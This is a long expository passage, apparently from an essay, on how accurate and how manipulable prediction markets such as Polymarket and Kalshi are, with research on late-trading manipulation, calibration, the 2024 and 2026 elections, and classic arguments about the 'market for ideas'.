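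After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of periods when the contract was priced near 50 cents, so a small price move could decide the result. In those periods, about a quarter of the late price movement reversed within ten seconds. If the trades had reflected news about Bitcoin, the price change should have lasted.

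Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of periods with the largest late imbalances for their level of trading, about 1,600 periods. In close contests where the late trading went against the favourite, the underdog won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in normal periods. If a trader holding 20,000 contracts on the underdog could raise its chances by that much, they would gain $4,800 on average, before the cost of trading the Bitcoin. Sides with a 90% to 100% chance just before the end lost 34% of the time when the late trading went against them, and 1% of the time in normal periods.

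A market maker might also trade Bitcoin at the end of a period to offset the risk from contracts it had sold. Dai and colleagues reject this explanation because a nearly decided contract leaves little risk to offset, and because a market maker would normally offset its risk gradually over the whole five minutes instead of in one burst.

Researchers identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods, when ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and broke even in the others. Some of them may simply have been lucky, because the researchers chose them partly for their profits in the suspicious periods.

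A change in the rules provides stronger evidence. On 7 August Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, and from 14 August it averaged over the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and the late pushes that remained no longer changed who won. The 921 accounts identified by the same method had made $7.4 million in suspicious periods during the 79 days before the change, but made $8,000 in an equally long period after it. Accounts that had just been lucky would also have made less after the change, but luck doesn't explain why the burst of Bitcoin trading stopped.

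Longer contracts also seem safer. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract had the same settlement rule, but late trading rose by only about 7%, and Dai and colleagues found no effect on the price.

A contract can still predict its own settlement well while this is going on, since traders who expect a push can allow for it. But the Bitcoin price becomes a worse guide to what Bitcoin is worth, because some of the people moving it know nothing about its value.

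### Questions that no event settles

No future event will settle whether a medieval king was murdered or whether it is wrong to eat meat. Scientific theories are sometimes easier to bet on, and Yudkowsky lost a $25 bet about the Higgs boson, but most theories never face a decisive test by a fixed date. An exchange can instead let traders bet on a related event that can be settled. Foresight Exchange, which used play money, had a contract on whether a scientific study would conclude that astrology can describe people's personalities. Its traders had to predict what researchers would publish, and a careless study could have made "yes" win even if astrology can't describe personalities.

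Osipov and Osipov propose a play-money market that needs no such event. A random draw weighted by the final price would choose the winning side, so if the final price is 80%, "yes" has an 80% chance of winning. Everyone starts with the same amount of money, and trading ends only after a quiet period whose length the organisers announce in advance. The organisers can then hand out real rewards in proportion to people's winnings. They invite everyone to trade as if the truth would settle the market, and to explain their evidence in a chat once they have traded.

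Suppose a hypothesis stands at 50%, and a biologist has unpublished data that would raise it to 80%. She buys contracts at 50 cents and posts the data. Other traders check it and bid the price up to 80 cents, so each of her contracts now has an 80% chance of paying $1, and she gains an average of 30 cents per contract. If she had kept the data to herself, the others would have had no reason to revise their estimates, and she would have expected no profit.

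Osipov and Osipov prove that following the invitation is the best choice for each participant who believes the others are following it. Their basic model assumes that people can verify shared evidence and ignore unsupported claims, and that so many participants have only public information that no one person can control the price. They also prove that the market ends with a public proof or disproof of the hypothesis, or with all the evidence made public. This second result assumes that each person's evidence proves the hypothesis, disproves it, rules out some of the ways it could be true, or rules out some of the ways it could be false.

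But the draw doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. If the biologist's hypothesis is false and her data are a fluke, she still has an 80% chance of winning. Now suppose that everyone expects the price to finish at 90% because a famous scientist believes the hypothesis. A contract is then worth 90 cents, so a sceptic who sells at 80 cents loses 10 cents on average, even if the hypothesis is false. In an ordinary market the sceptic could ignore the crowd and wait for settlement, but here the crowd's final opinion sets the odds of the draw.

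The market therefore rewards agreement, and rewards truth only when people expect evidence to change one another's minds. The invitation is meant to create that expectation. Osipov and Osipov argue that it would also hold under more realistic conditions, such as partly shared knowledge and attempts at manipulation, but they say these arguments are not completely rigorous.

The chat deals with one of the problems in Allen and colleagues' model, where private reports lose influence because other people can't see them. Once the biologist posts her data, everyone can see it, and a trader trying to predict the others has no reason to give it less weight than it deserves. Knowledge she can't demonstrate, such as a feel for which experiments tend to go wrong, is worth less to her unless others share it and trade on it too.

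The proposal is therefore most promising for questions such as whether a mathematical conjecture is true, where a participant can post a proof and the others can check it. In a market on whether eating meat is wrong, participants could post arguments but would have no agreed way to verify them. Someone who found a sound argument but expected the others to reject it would do better to bet against its conclusion.

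## How accurate prediction markets have been

Most prediction-market contracts settle within months, so researchers can compare past prices with what happened. They have done this for hundreds of thousands of contracts, but they disagree about how to measure the prices' accuracy, and the same prices can look excellent or mediocre depending on the measure.

### Calibration and accuracy

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that 74% of the yes-or-no contracts Polymarket had settled by September 2026 ended in "no". Someone who gave each event a 26% chance would have been perfectly calibrated, because 26% of them happened, but these forecasts would not have shown which events were more likely.

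Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, and 26 of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score | On the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 26% for every event | Yes | 0.192 | 74% |
| Ben | 80% for 25 events, of which 20 happen, and 8% for the other 75, of which 6 happen | Yes | 0.095 | 89% |
| Cal | 70% for every event that happens and 30% for every event that doesn't | No | 0.090 | 100% |

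Ann and Ben are equally well calibrated, but only Ben separates likely events from unlikely ones. Cal is poorly calibrated, since the events he puts at 70% always happen, yet he has the best Brier score. Anyone who noticed that he is underconfident could adjust his forecasts to make them perfect.

A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability given in each forecast. This is 0.25 for someone who always says 50% and falls toward zero as the forecasts approach 0% or 100%. Calibrated forecasters are therefore more accurate when their forecasts are closer to 0% or 100%.

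Brier scores also depend on the questions, so they are comparable only when people forecast the same events. Nobody can expect to do better than 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin, while someone who forecasts only safe seats in Congress will score close to zero.

Exchanges often advertise a simpler figure. In March 2025 Polymarket reported 90.4% accuracy one month before settlement, counting a price as correct if it was on the same side of 50 cents as the outcome. By this measure Ann is right 74% of the time, although she never expected any of the events to happen. Fan and colleagues recommend that platforms also report recall, which is how often the price was at least 50 cents for events that happened. Ann's recall is zero and Ben's is 77%.

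### Four exchanges in the 2024 campaign

Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. In a summary quoted in Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, they reported that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

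In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Kalshi spokesman Jack Such objects that calibration is the proper measure and says Kalshi's is almost perfect. He is right that counting hits treats a 30-cent contract as a failure whenever the event happens, even though such events should happen 30% of the time. But calibration alone would rate Ann as good a forecaster as Ben. Clinton and Huang also used Brier scores, which would distinguish between the two.

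The exchanges didn't all offer the same contracts, which makes their accuracy ranking less informative. PredictIt may have come first in the larger comparison partly because its questions were easier. On the presidential race alone, Crane and Strumpf found it less accurate than Kalshi.

Clinton told DL News that accuracy was not really the point of the paper. He and Huang found that exchanges priced the same outcome differently, and that daily price changes on one exchange were largely unrelated to those on another. Prices should have moved together if traders were responding to the same political news, so he concluded that traders were mostly reacting to one another. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price rise one day tended to precede a fall the next. Signs of inefficiency increased in the last two weeks before the election, when information was most plentiful.

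A price is not efficient if its rises predict falls, though some of these reversals are harmless. If buyers pay 61 cents and sellers receive 59, the last recorded price can bounce between the two without giving anyone a chance to profit. Clinton and Huang's finding that daily price changes were unrelated across markets is harder to dismiss as harmless. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi's prices stayed close to those elsewhere, but both findings can be true if the daily changes were mostly noise around a similar level.

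### Political prices too close to 50 cents

A much larger study checks calibration directly. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. He fitted a formula that converts the odds implied by a price into the odds that the event really had. Leaving out a term for any general bias toward "yes" or "no", it is

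true odds = (odds in the price)^b.

If b is 1, the prices are calibrated. If b is larger than 1, they are too close to 50 cents, so favourites cost too little and longshots too much. If it is smaller than 1, the prices are too extreme. These are some of his estimates for Kalshi:

| Subject | 3–6 hours before closing | 1–2 days | 2–7 days | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
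| Sports | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

A political contract that costs 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. With b at 1.83, the true odds are about 4.7 to 1, a chance of between 82% and 83%. Le also checked the results without assuming this formula. A price of 75 cents was too low for political contracts, which paid out about 89% of the time, and too high for weather contracts, which paid out 69% of the time.

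The political pattern also appears on Polymarket, where b averaged 1.45. If the pattern is real, someone who bought political contracts at 75 cents gained almost 14 cents on each, and it is not obvious why traders left so much profit unclaimed. The cost of tying up money can explain part of the error in contracts months from settlement, but very little of it in the last week. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that bold bettors would pull prices toward 50 cents, which could account for some of the rest.

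Favourites may also have done well by chance in the few elections the data cover. All the contracts on one election night depend on the same voters and polling errors, so thousands of contracts may amount to only a handful of independent tests. Le allowed for this and concluded that about half of the variation in his estimates was noise. He still considers the political pattern his most robust finding.

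Le's results for large trades fit poorly with the idea that a well-funded minority corrects prices. On Kalshi, b was 1.19 for political trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so prices were worse calibrated for the large trades. The difference was less certain on Polymarket, and Le doesn't claim to know what caused it.

### Interest rates and air strikes

Prediction markets have their best record on decisions scheduled in advance. Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright compared Kalshi's prices with professional forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. From 2022 to mid-2025, the outcome that Kalshi's traders thought most likely on the day before a meeting always occurred. The researchers call this a statistically significant improvement on federal funds futures, the contracts that Wall Street uses to predict the same decisions.

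Kalshi's advantage in predicting Fed decisions comes largely from one meeting. In September 2024, the Fed cut rates by half a percentage point when other forecasters were divided. This was the only decision in the period that those forecasters got wrong, according to *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026). The Fed meets eight times a year, so the record covers fewer than 30 decisions. For inflation and unemployment, Kalshi's errors were almost the same as those of the economists whom Bloomberg surveys. Kalshi's own study found that its inflation forecasts had a 40% smaller average error than the consensus, but the independent researchers found no such gap.

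Fan and colleagues compared Polymarket's prices for central banks' rate decisions with its prices for unscheduled events. Prices were right for all 51 rate decisions, which came from five central banks. The unscheduled events were 208 sudden events in geopolitical conflicts, such as air strikes, each dated by its first public report. One day before that report, the price was at least 50 cents for only 56% of them.

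A recall of 56% is compatible with accurate prices. If 100 possible strikes each have a 20% chance, about 20 will happen, and a market that correctly prices each one at 20 cents will have a recall of zero. The figure shows how little traders knew about the timing of attacks that governments were trying to keep secret.

Timing is also where prices are easiest to misread. A week before the American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket had 25 open contracts on whether a strike would occur by a particular date. The contract for 28 February cost 20 cents, the one for 31 March cost 63, and the one for 31 December cost 75. Traders therefore thought a strike likely during the year. If one came, they put the chance that it would come within the week at only

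0.20 / 0.75 = 27%.

Across 338 such sets of contracts, the researchers estimate that about one-eighth of the information in prices was about when an event would happen, and the rest was about whether it would. A newspaper that quotes only the December price may lead readers to think an attack is imminent, when traders expect it later or not at all.

### Betting on other people's resolutions

On Manifold, a play-money exchange, people can open markets on events in their own lives, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. Psychologists have found that people are too optimistic about their own plans and that observers are less so. A crowd of observers should therefore price these contracts well, and might even be too pessimistic.

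In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 markets in which people asked whether they would achieve a personal goal, and found that prices were too optimistic on average. The average final price was 49.4%, but people achieved their goals 45.0% of the time. In markets on outside events, the average price was 42.8% and the events happened 41.9% of the time. Part of the difference arose because the two groups of markets had different prices. At the same price, markets on personal goals overestimated the chance of success by 2.2 percentage points more than markets on outside events did.

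The error came from the observers' trading. The overpricing appeared even in markets where the person with the goal never traded. Most markets, whether on personal goals or outside events, opened at 50%. On the first day, observers sold contracts on outside events, which moved prices toward the rate at which such events usually happen, but they hardly did so for personal goals. The overpricing was absent when the question was about something the person wouldn't want, such as falling ill.

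Chen and colleagues tried to correct the prices with a formula based on earlier markets, but this improved the forecasts by only 1.5%. The main problem was that traders couldn't tell who would succeed. At the end, 37% of the personal markets still had prices between 20% and 80%, compared with 17% of the markets on outside events. In the personal markets, trades by the person in question accounted for 38% of the price movement toward the right answer, compared with 9% for trades by people who opened markets on other subjects. Traders can't pool information that only one of them has, and that person may have little reason to trade for play money.

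### What a poll measures and what a price measures

A poll estimates how many people will vote for a candidate, while a market price estimates the chance that the candidate will win. News reports after an election often compare the two as if both were forecasts. In *Prediction markets vs. polls*, Williams (2026) concludes that markets largely did better than late polls at identifying the winners of several key races in the November 2026 US midterms.

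Axios' *New Jersey governor's race* (2025) illustrates the difference between a poll result and a market price with 100 voters who always vote and always tell the truth. If 51 of them support a candidate, a poll of all 100 gives that candidate 51%, but a contract on the candidate should cost nearly $1. Real polls have errors. Suppose a candidate leads by two points, and the error in such leads follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of four points. The lead is half a standard deviation above zero, so the candidate has about a 69% chance of winning. Forecasting models do this calculation with many polls and other evidence, so it is fairer to compare markets with these models than with raw polls.

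The New York Times compared prediction markets with election forecasts for the midterms. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the markets "performed no better than election forecasts" for most of the race. The markets did better as Election Day approached, because by then the polls and forecasts had become stale.

*Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compared Polymarket's forecasts for the House of Representatives with those from the model of Nate Silver, probably America's best-known election forecaster. Polymarket had the better Brier score, which surprised McClure, but he cautions that a single contest doesn't show that the market is better in general.

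Prediction markets also aren't independent of polls. In September, Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, used markets to check whether polls might be exaggerating the Democrats' lead, and found that traders thought the polls were basically right. But traders read polls too, and Yglesias writes in his subtitle that the markets "don’t seem to add much to polling". If a price of 80 cents comes mostly from polls, someone who has already seen those polls should hardly become more confident after seeing the price.

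### Upsets in 2026

The Democrats won both houses of Congress, as the markets had expected. People had bet more than $1.48 billion on the elections, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026), and a person familiar with Polymarket told Reuters that the platform's forecasts were about 98% accurate. That figure is hard to interpret because most seats in Congress are safe, so anyone who assumed they would not change hands would also get most of them right.

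The most prominent miss was in South Carolina's Senate race. Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026) reports that on the afternoon of the vote, Kalshi and Polymarket prices gave the Republican Darline Graham a 70% chance of winning, but the Democrat Annie Andrews won. No Democrat had won a Senate seat there for 28 years.

Earlier in the year, traders had been much more confident and still wrong. In August they gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, and she lost by less than half a percentage point. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, also cites Spencer Pratt, who had about a 75% chance of reaching the second round of the Los Angeles mayoral election and finished third, and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky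 congressman who had similar odds and lost his primary. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), reports that candidates with chances as high as 90% also lost elections in Brazil and Serbia.

Luana Lopes Lara, a founder of Kalshi, replied to the Wisconsin result that "5% is not 0%". This is true, but it could be said after any upset. To judge the prices, we would need to count how often such favourites lost across all elections, including the ones that went as expected and that nobody wrote about.

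The upsets also cast some doubt on Le's political pattern. He estimates b at about 1.5 a day or two before a vote. Using that estimate to correct Hong's 95% would have raised her odds from 19 to 1 to about 83 to 1, a chance of almost 99%. One election doesn't refute the pattern, but several beaten favourites in a year might weaken it.

In Wisconsin, polls had also predicted an easy win for Hong. If nearly all the traders relied on those polls, they shared the same error, and trading with each other would not have corrected it.

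### Averages that beat the price

Unlike opinion polls, prediction markets have participants estimate probabilities, reward them for accuracy, and give some of them more influence than others. To find out whether the trading itself improves forecasts, researchers therefore have to compare markets with surveys in which people also state probabilities and earn rewards or recognition for accuracy.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues published the best-known comparison of prediction markets and forecasting polls in 2017. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade with one another or to state probabilities on 261 questions about world events over two years. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities. But they were less accurate than a weighted average of forecasts from people who worked in teams. That average gave more weight to recent forecasts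 and to people with good records, and was then adjusted away from 50%.

This last adjustment uses the same kind of formula as Le's. If two people each move from 50% to 70% on separate evidence, their pooled information supports 84%. Squaring the odds of 7 to 3 gives that figure, so b should be 2. If both had read the same article, 70% would already be right and b should be 1. Statisticians can't see who has read what, so they estimate b from questions whose outcomes are known.

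Political prices with a b of 1.5 or more therefore resemble an unadjusted average. One explanation is that political traders largely average their opinions instead of inferring one another's evidence from the price. Some traders in laboratory markets also failed to make that inference. But bold betting would produce the same pattern.

Good Judgment is a company that employs "Superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared their forecasts with Polymarket's prices for 16 races on the day before the midterms. The count in Alaska was unfinished. If the Democrat won there, the Superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.086 and Polymarket's would be 0.101 (lower is better). If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

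Most of this gap comes from four states.

| State | Superforecasters' chance for the Democrat | Polymarket's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% |

Democrats won all four races, which together account for about four-fifths of the difference. Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so anyone slightly more optimistic about them would have scored better, whether from skill or luck. This makes the 16 races closer to one test than to 16 independent ones. Good Judgment was also scoring its own forecasters.

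The 2017 experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that people can get most of a market's accuracy without a market if someone scores their forecasts and gives more weight to people with better scores. A market doesn't need anyone to do this. Real-money exchanges are now far larger than the one in the experiment, so they may have improved. But Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026), an essay by a former technology chief of the forecasting site Metaculus, notes that exchanges and other forecasting sites have too few questions in common for a good comparison. He concludes that Kalshi and Polymarket haven't proved more accurate than earlier methods. He now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he also has an interest in the question.

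### Buying a higher price

Someone who wants a candidate to look like a winner could buy contracts on that candidate. The traditional view is that such people lose money and attract others who correct the price. A donor who pays 50 cents for a contract worth 40 is a noise trader, and the chance to sell at that price may lead more people to research the question.

In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders to push the price up. They found that the other traders compensated and prices were no less accurate. But everyone in the experiment knew that manipulators might be present. On an ordinary exchange, traders who see a large purchase have to consider that the buyer may know something they don't.

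In a field experiment, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed random trades in 817 markets and recorded the prices every hour. Because the trades were random, news about the events can't explain the later price differences between markets. The trades' effects on prices had partly faded after 60 days but were still visible. Prices were harder to move in markets that had more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities to compare with the price.

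The experiment took place on Manifold, where someone who corrects a price earns only play money. Real-money traders have more reason to act, but many real-money markets are also small. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted 7,466 markets on the midterm races by 10 August, on which traders had spent $133 million. That is an average of about $18,000 per market, and the best-known races drew much more than that.

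For large markets, the worry is that a single very rich trader could distort the price. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with such a trader and found that they moved the price roughly in proportion to their share of the money and the size of their error. A similar result follows from the formula in which the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If someone with 20% of the money thinks the chance is 90%, and everyone else thinks it is 50%, the price is 58 cents. In the simulations, the other traders eventually brought the price back, but took longer if they learned slowly or treated the price itself as evidence.

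In 2024 a French trader known as Théo held about $42 million in bets on a Republican victory, spread over four Polymarket accounts. At one point he owned more than 20% of the contracts that would pay if Trump won. Many people suspected he had distorted the price, but Trump won and Théo made a fortune. A biased trader and a well-informed one would have placed the same bets, so other traders could not tell from his bets alone which he was.

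### From a price jump to a headline

A manipulator may not need to move a price for long, because a newspaper article that quotes the price while it is high will still be there after the price falls. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examines which prices reach the news. It links 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 to 6,990 articles, identifies 1,582 sentences that quoted market odds, and matches 918 of them to particular markets.

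They then found 44,976 jumps of at least five percentage points accompanied by heavy trading in one direction. In the following days, journalists quoted the market about 33% more often than usual. Important news could both move a price and prompt journalists to write about it, so this doesn't show that the jumps caused the quotations. It also doesn't show that anyone was manipulating the prices. A market's existing prominence predicted quotation much better than the size of the jump did.

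The researchers also estimated what publicity might cost. They divided the money that accompanied a five-point move by the share of such moves that journalists quoted. For example, if a five-point move takes $50,000 in an obscure market and journalists quote one such move in 20, each quotation costs $1 million. If it takes $400,000 in a famous market and they quote half, each quotation costs $800,000. The actual estimates were between $0.7 million and $1.0 million for both obscure and famous markets.

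Ibrahim and Zaki warn that this is an accounting ratio, not a price at which someone could reliably buy coverage. The sum is also the amount traded, not the amount lost, since the buyer keeps contracts that may pay out. A national campaign could afford it, but other traders are most likely to notice the error in a contract on a closely followed race.

### When prices have been reliable

Exchange operators say that more trading makes prices more accurate. Asterisk tested this on thousands of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on subjects that might be useful to people other than bettors. Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Shorter contracts showed no statistically significant relationship between trading and accuracy. The potentially useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 but have not improved since.

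Prices are less likely to be accurate when there is very little trading, however. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it offered weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which attracted about $8,000 each. One would pay out if Germany had more than 35,000 cases in the week ending 28 December. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, that contract cost 3 cents, but it ended up paying out.

Prices have been most accurate shortly before a scheduled event, when many people were trading and good evidence was public. Federal Reserve decisions meet all of these conditions, and traders can also check their estimates against the futures market. Elections meet most of them in the final days, but a polling error can mislead everyone at once. Traders have much less public evidence about surprise attacks or a stranger's thesis. When an election is several months away, a lot can change before the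 vote.

Most of these conditions also help other forecasters. Where prices have been most accurate, economists and polling models have usually been nearly as good. The market's clearest advantage has been speed. Its price can change within minutes of a news report, while the New York Fed's survey of bond dealers comes out about every six weeks. Someone who wants to know the likely result of tomorrow's Fed meeting can safely use the price. For a thinly traded question that no pollster or economist has studied, the price may be the only estimate available, but there is much less evidence that it is accurate.

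## Public opinion as a market for ideas

Traders on a prediction market lose money when they are wrong, but most people lose none by holding a wrong opinion about, for example, how much the government spends on foreign aid. Public debate is a market only in the looser sense that opinions compete for acceptance. Sparrow and Goodin (2001), in *The competition of ideas*, describe the usual claim that this competition is productive because good and true ideas win and false ones disappear. People often trace the claim to both Mill and Holmes, but only Holmes treated an idea's success as a sign of its truth.

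### What Mill and Holmes argued

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave several reasons why nobody should silence an opinion. The opinion may be true or partly true. And people who never hear a true opinion challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and lose sight of what it means. These reasons don't depend on the most popular opinion being true. Mill thought that on any question that isn't self-evident, 99 people out of 100 are incapable of judging. He believed that people are generally sensible because they can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. In his view, the safest beliefs rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

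Anyone who thinks a price on an exchange is wrong can trade against it and make money if they turn out to be right. In John Stuart Mill's England, people who were right to challenge public opinion were more likely to be punished than rewarded. Mill observed in *On Liberty* that people who depended on others for their income could lose it by expressing an unpopular opinion, so they kept such opinions to themselves. Anyone who judged public opinion by what people said would therefore have overestimated how much they agreed.

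Mill called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of those "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. He said the authorities had suppressed the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther. Truth's real advantage, he thought, is that people can keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when nobody manages to suppress it. This may take centuries, so it gives no particular reason to trust what the majority believes today. Mill was also skeptical of people who defer to "the world", because they usually mean their own party, church or class. He wrote that the same causes that made someone an Anglican in London would have made them a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

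In *Abrams v. United States* (1919), the US Supreme Court upheld prison sentences of up to twenty years for people who had published two leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He argued that the best test of truth is whether a thought can "get itself accepted" against rival ideas, as a product must in a market. If he was right, an opinion's acceptance is evidence that it is true, much as a share's price is evidence of what the share is worth.

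Holmes called this theory an experiment, and the best test available could still be a poor one. He also didn't explain why competition should favour the truth when people aren't paid for correcting an opinion the way traders are paid for correcting a price. The question matters in practice because the belief that competition produces truth has heavily influenced American law and regulation, as Gentzkow and Shapiro note in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*.

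### What people buy, and what they pay

The legal scholar Gregory Brazeal posed the problem in the title of a 2011 article, *How Much Does a Belief Cost?* In public debate, readers give newspapers money, audiences give speakers attention, and voters give politicians votes. A person who adopts a false belief may also be harmed later if it leads to a bad decision. Someone who buys a $20 book about a useless cancer diet might die because they relied on it, while someone who hears a false theory of the trade deficit for free on the radio will probably never be harmed by believing it. Of all these exchanges and losses, only the losses from acting on a belief depend directly on whether it is true.

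In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974), the economist Ronald Coase asked why educated people wanted governments to regulate goods but leave ideas alone. These people assumed that shoppers needed protection when choosing food, yet trusted them to choose between economic policies. Coase saw no fundamental difference between the two markets. In both, sellers have some reasons to be honest and some to be dishonest, and buyers don't know very much.

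He argued that, by economists' usual standards, the case for government intervention is much stronger for ideas than for goods. People who spread proposals aren't paid for the benefits to others and don't compensate anyone the proposals harm. Economists call these side effects externalities and expect markets with large ones to work badly.

Coase wanted people to be consistent about how competent they think governments are, but he didn't conclude that governments should license newspapers. He suspected that intellectuals opposed regulation of ideas because they earn their living from ideas. He quoted the poet John Milton, who asked in 1644 "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter", and found this picture too one-sided to be convincing. Newspapers, which present themselves as defenders of a free press, had not behaved much better than other businesses. British papers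 supported the BBC's broadcasting monopoly because they feared that commercial stations would take their advertisers. They also got the government to keep the BBC from broadcasting news before 7 p.m.

Coase also suggested that the public is usually more interested in the struggle between truth and falsehood than in the truth itself. Writers and speakers need controversies, which end if one side wins completely. Unlike commentators, who have to find another question once they settle one, traders on a prediction market want the question settled because that is when they get paid.

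### Competition gives people what they want

In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), the philosopher Goldman and the economist Cox examine the claim that people will have more true beliefs if only the market regulates speech. They argue that supporters of this claim have misunderstood what competition maximises. In theory, a perfectly competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off, and each person's own preferences determine what counts as better. So if people want horoscopes, an efficient market will supply well-written ones at a low price, whether or not they are accurate.

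Readers who do want the truth may also fail to get it. They pay for a report before they know what is in it, and even afterwards they may not be able to judge whether it is accurate. Goldman and Cox cite George Akerlof's theory of used cars, in which bad cars drive good ones out of the market because buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose a careful newspaper costs $1.50 a copy to produce and a careless one costs 50 cents. Readers would pay $2 for the careful paper and 60 cents for the careless one if they knew which was which. If they don't, and half the papers on sale are careful, they will pay at most

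0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $0.60 = $1.30.

The careful paper loses 20 cents on every copy and closes. Readers then expect all newspapers to be careless, so they pay 60 cents a copy, which is still enough to keep the careless paper in business. A careful paper can avoid closing by building a reputation for accuracy, but only if readers eventually find out which of its reports were true.

Competition can force sellers to be honest. Suppose inspectors give every restaurant a hygiene score, which it may display or hide. The cleanest restaurants display theirs, so customers assume that the others are worse than average. The best of those then have a reason to display their scores too, and so on until only the dirtiest hide theirs. Goldman and Cox point out that this works only if people can check the information and someone punishes lies. Voters usually can't check a politician's account of a trade deal,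 and nobody fines the politician for getting it wrong.

They also compare free debate with a trial. Each side in a court argues its own case, but a judge can exclude evidence, even relevant evidence, that is likely to mislead the jury. So people who designed an institution to find out the truth didn't rely on competition alone. A government wouldn't necessarily improve public debate by excluding misleading evidence, since it may be less impartial than a judge.

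### A hundredth of a cent

In his 2006 essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that people care less about the truth and relax their standards of reasoning when their mistakes do them little harm. He calls this rational irrationality.

Suppose a mistaken policy would cost a voter $1,000, and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding whether the government adopts it. On average, her error costs her

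$1,000 / 10,000,000 = $0.0001,

or a hundredth of a cent. If it is worth even a dollar to her to be able to blame foreigners for the country's economic problems, the false belief is a bargain. If she made a similar mistake about how much alcohol she could safely drink, she would bear the whole cost herself.

Economists had long argued that voters stay ignorant because a single vote isn't worth the trouble of studying the issues. Caplan thinks ignorance alone can't explain voters' attitudes. A person who hasn't studied immigration should have no opinion about its effects, but many people who know little about the subject are sure immigration is a disaster and get angry at anyone who disagrees.

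An error that does little harm when one voter makes it can do a lot of harm when many do. If 100 million voters mistakenly support the same policy, for example, it passes and each of them loses $1,000. Caplan compares this to air pollution, which nobody notices when only one person causes it.

The calculation works best for a selfish voter, but Caplan thinks voters mostly aren't selfish. Their material interests predict their votes poorly, and they tend to support whatever they believe is best for society. If the mistaken policy would cost each of 300 million people $1,000, a vote for it with a one in ten million chance of being decisive does $30,000 of damage on average. A voter who cared about other people a thousandth as much as herself would count that as a loss of about $30, which gives her a reason to check her facts. So the argument has to assume that voters want to feel they are helping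 more than they want to help. This is plausible, because a voter will almost never find out whether her vote did any good.

### Errors that point the same way

If people's political errors were random, they might cancel out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 voters know that a policy is harmful and the other 900 know nothing about it. If the 900 split evenly, the policy loses by 550 votes to 450, and the informed voters have decided the election. But if 60% of the 900 vote for the policy because it sounds good, it wins by 540 to 460. The informed voters can defeat the policy only if fewer than 500 of the others mistakenly support it.

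Caplan therefore needs to show that voters tend to err in the same direction. He used the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, in which the public and professional economists answered the same questions. Among non-economists, 47% said that "too many immigrants" was a major reason why the economy wasn't doing better, while 80% of the economists said it wasn't a reason at all. The public was also more suspicious of foreign trade and more pessimistic about the economy in general.

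Economists' higher incomes and safer jobs seem to explain little of their disagreement with the public. When Caplan adjusted the results for income, job security, gender and race, the differences became only slightly smaller. Adjusting for party and ideology made them slightly larger, because the typical economist was a moderate Democrat.

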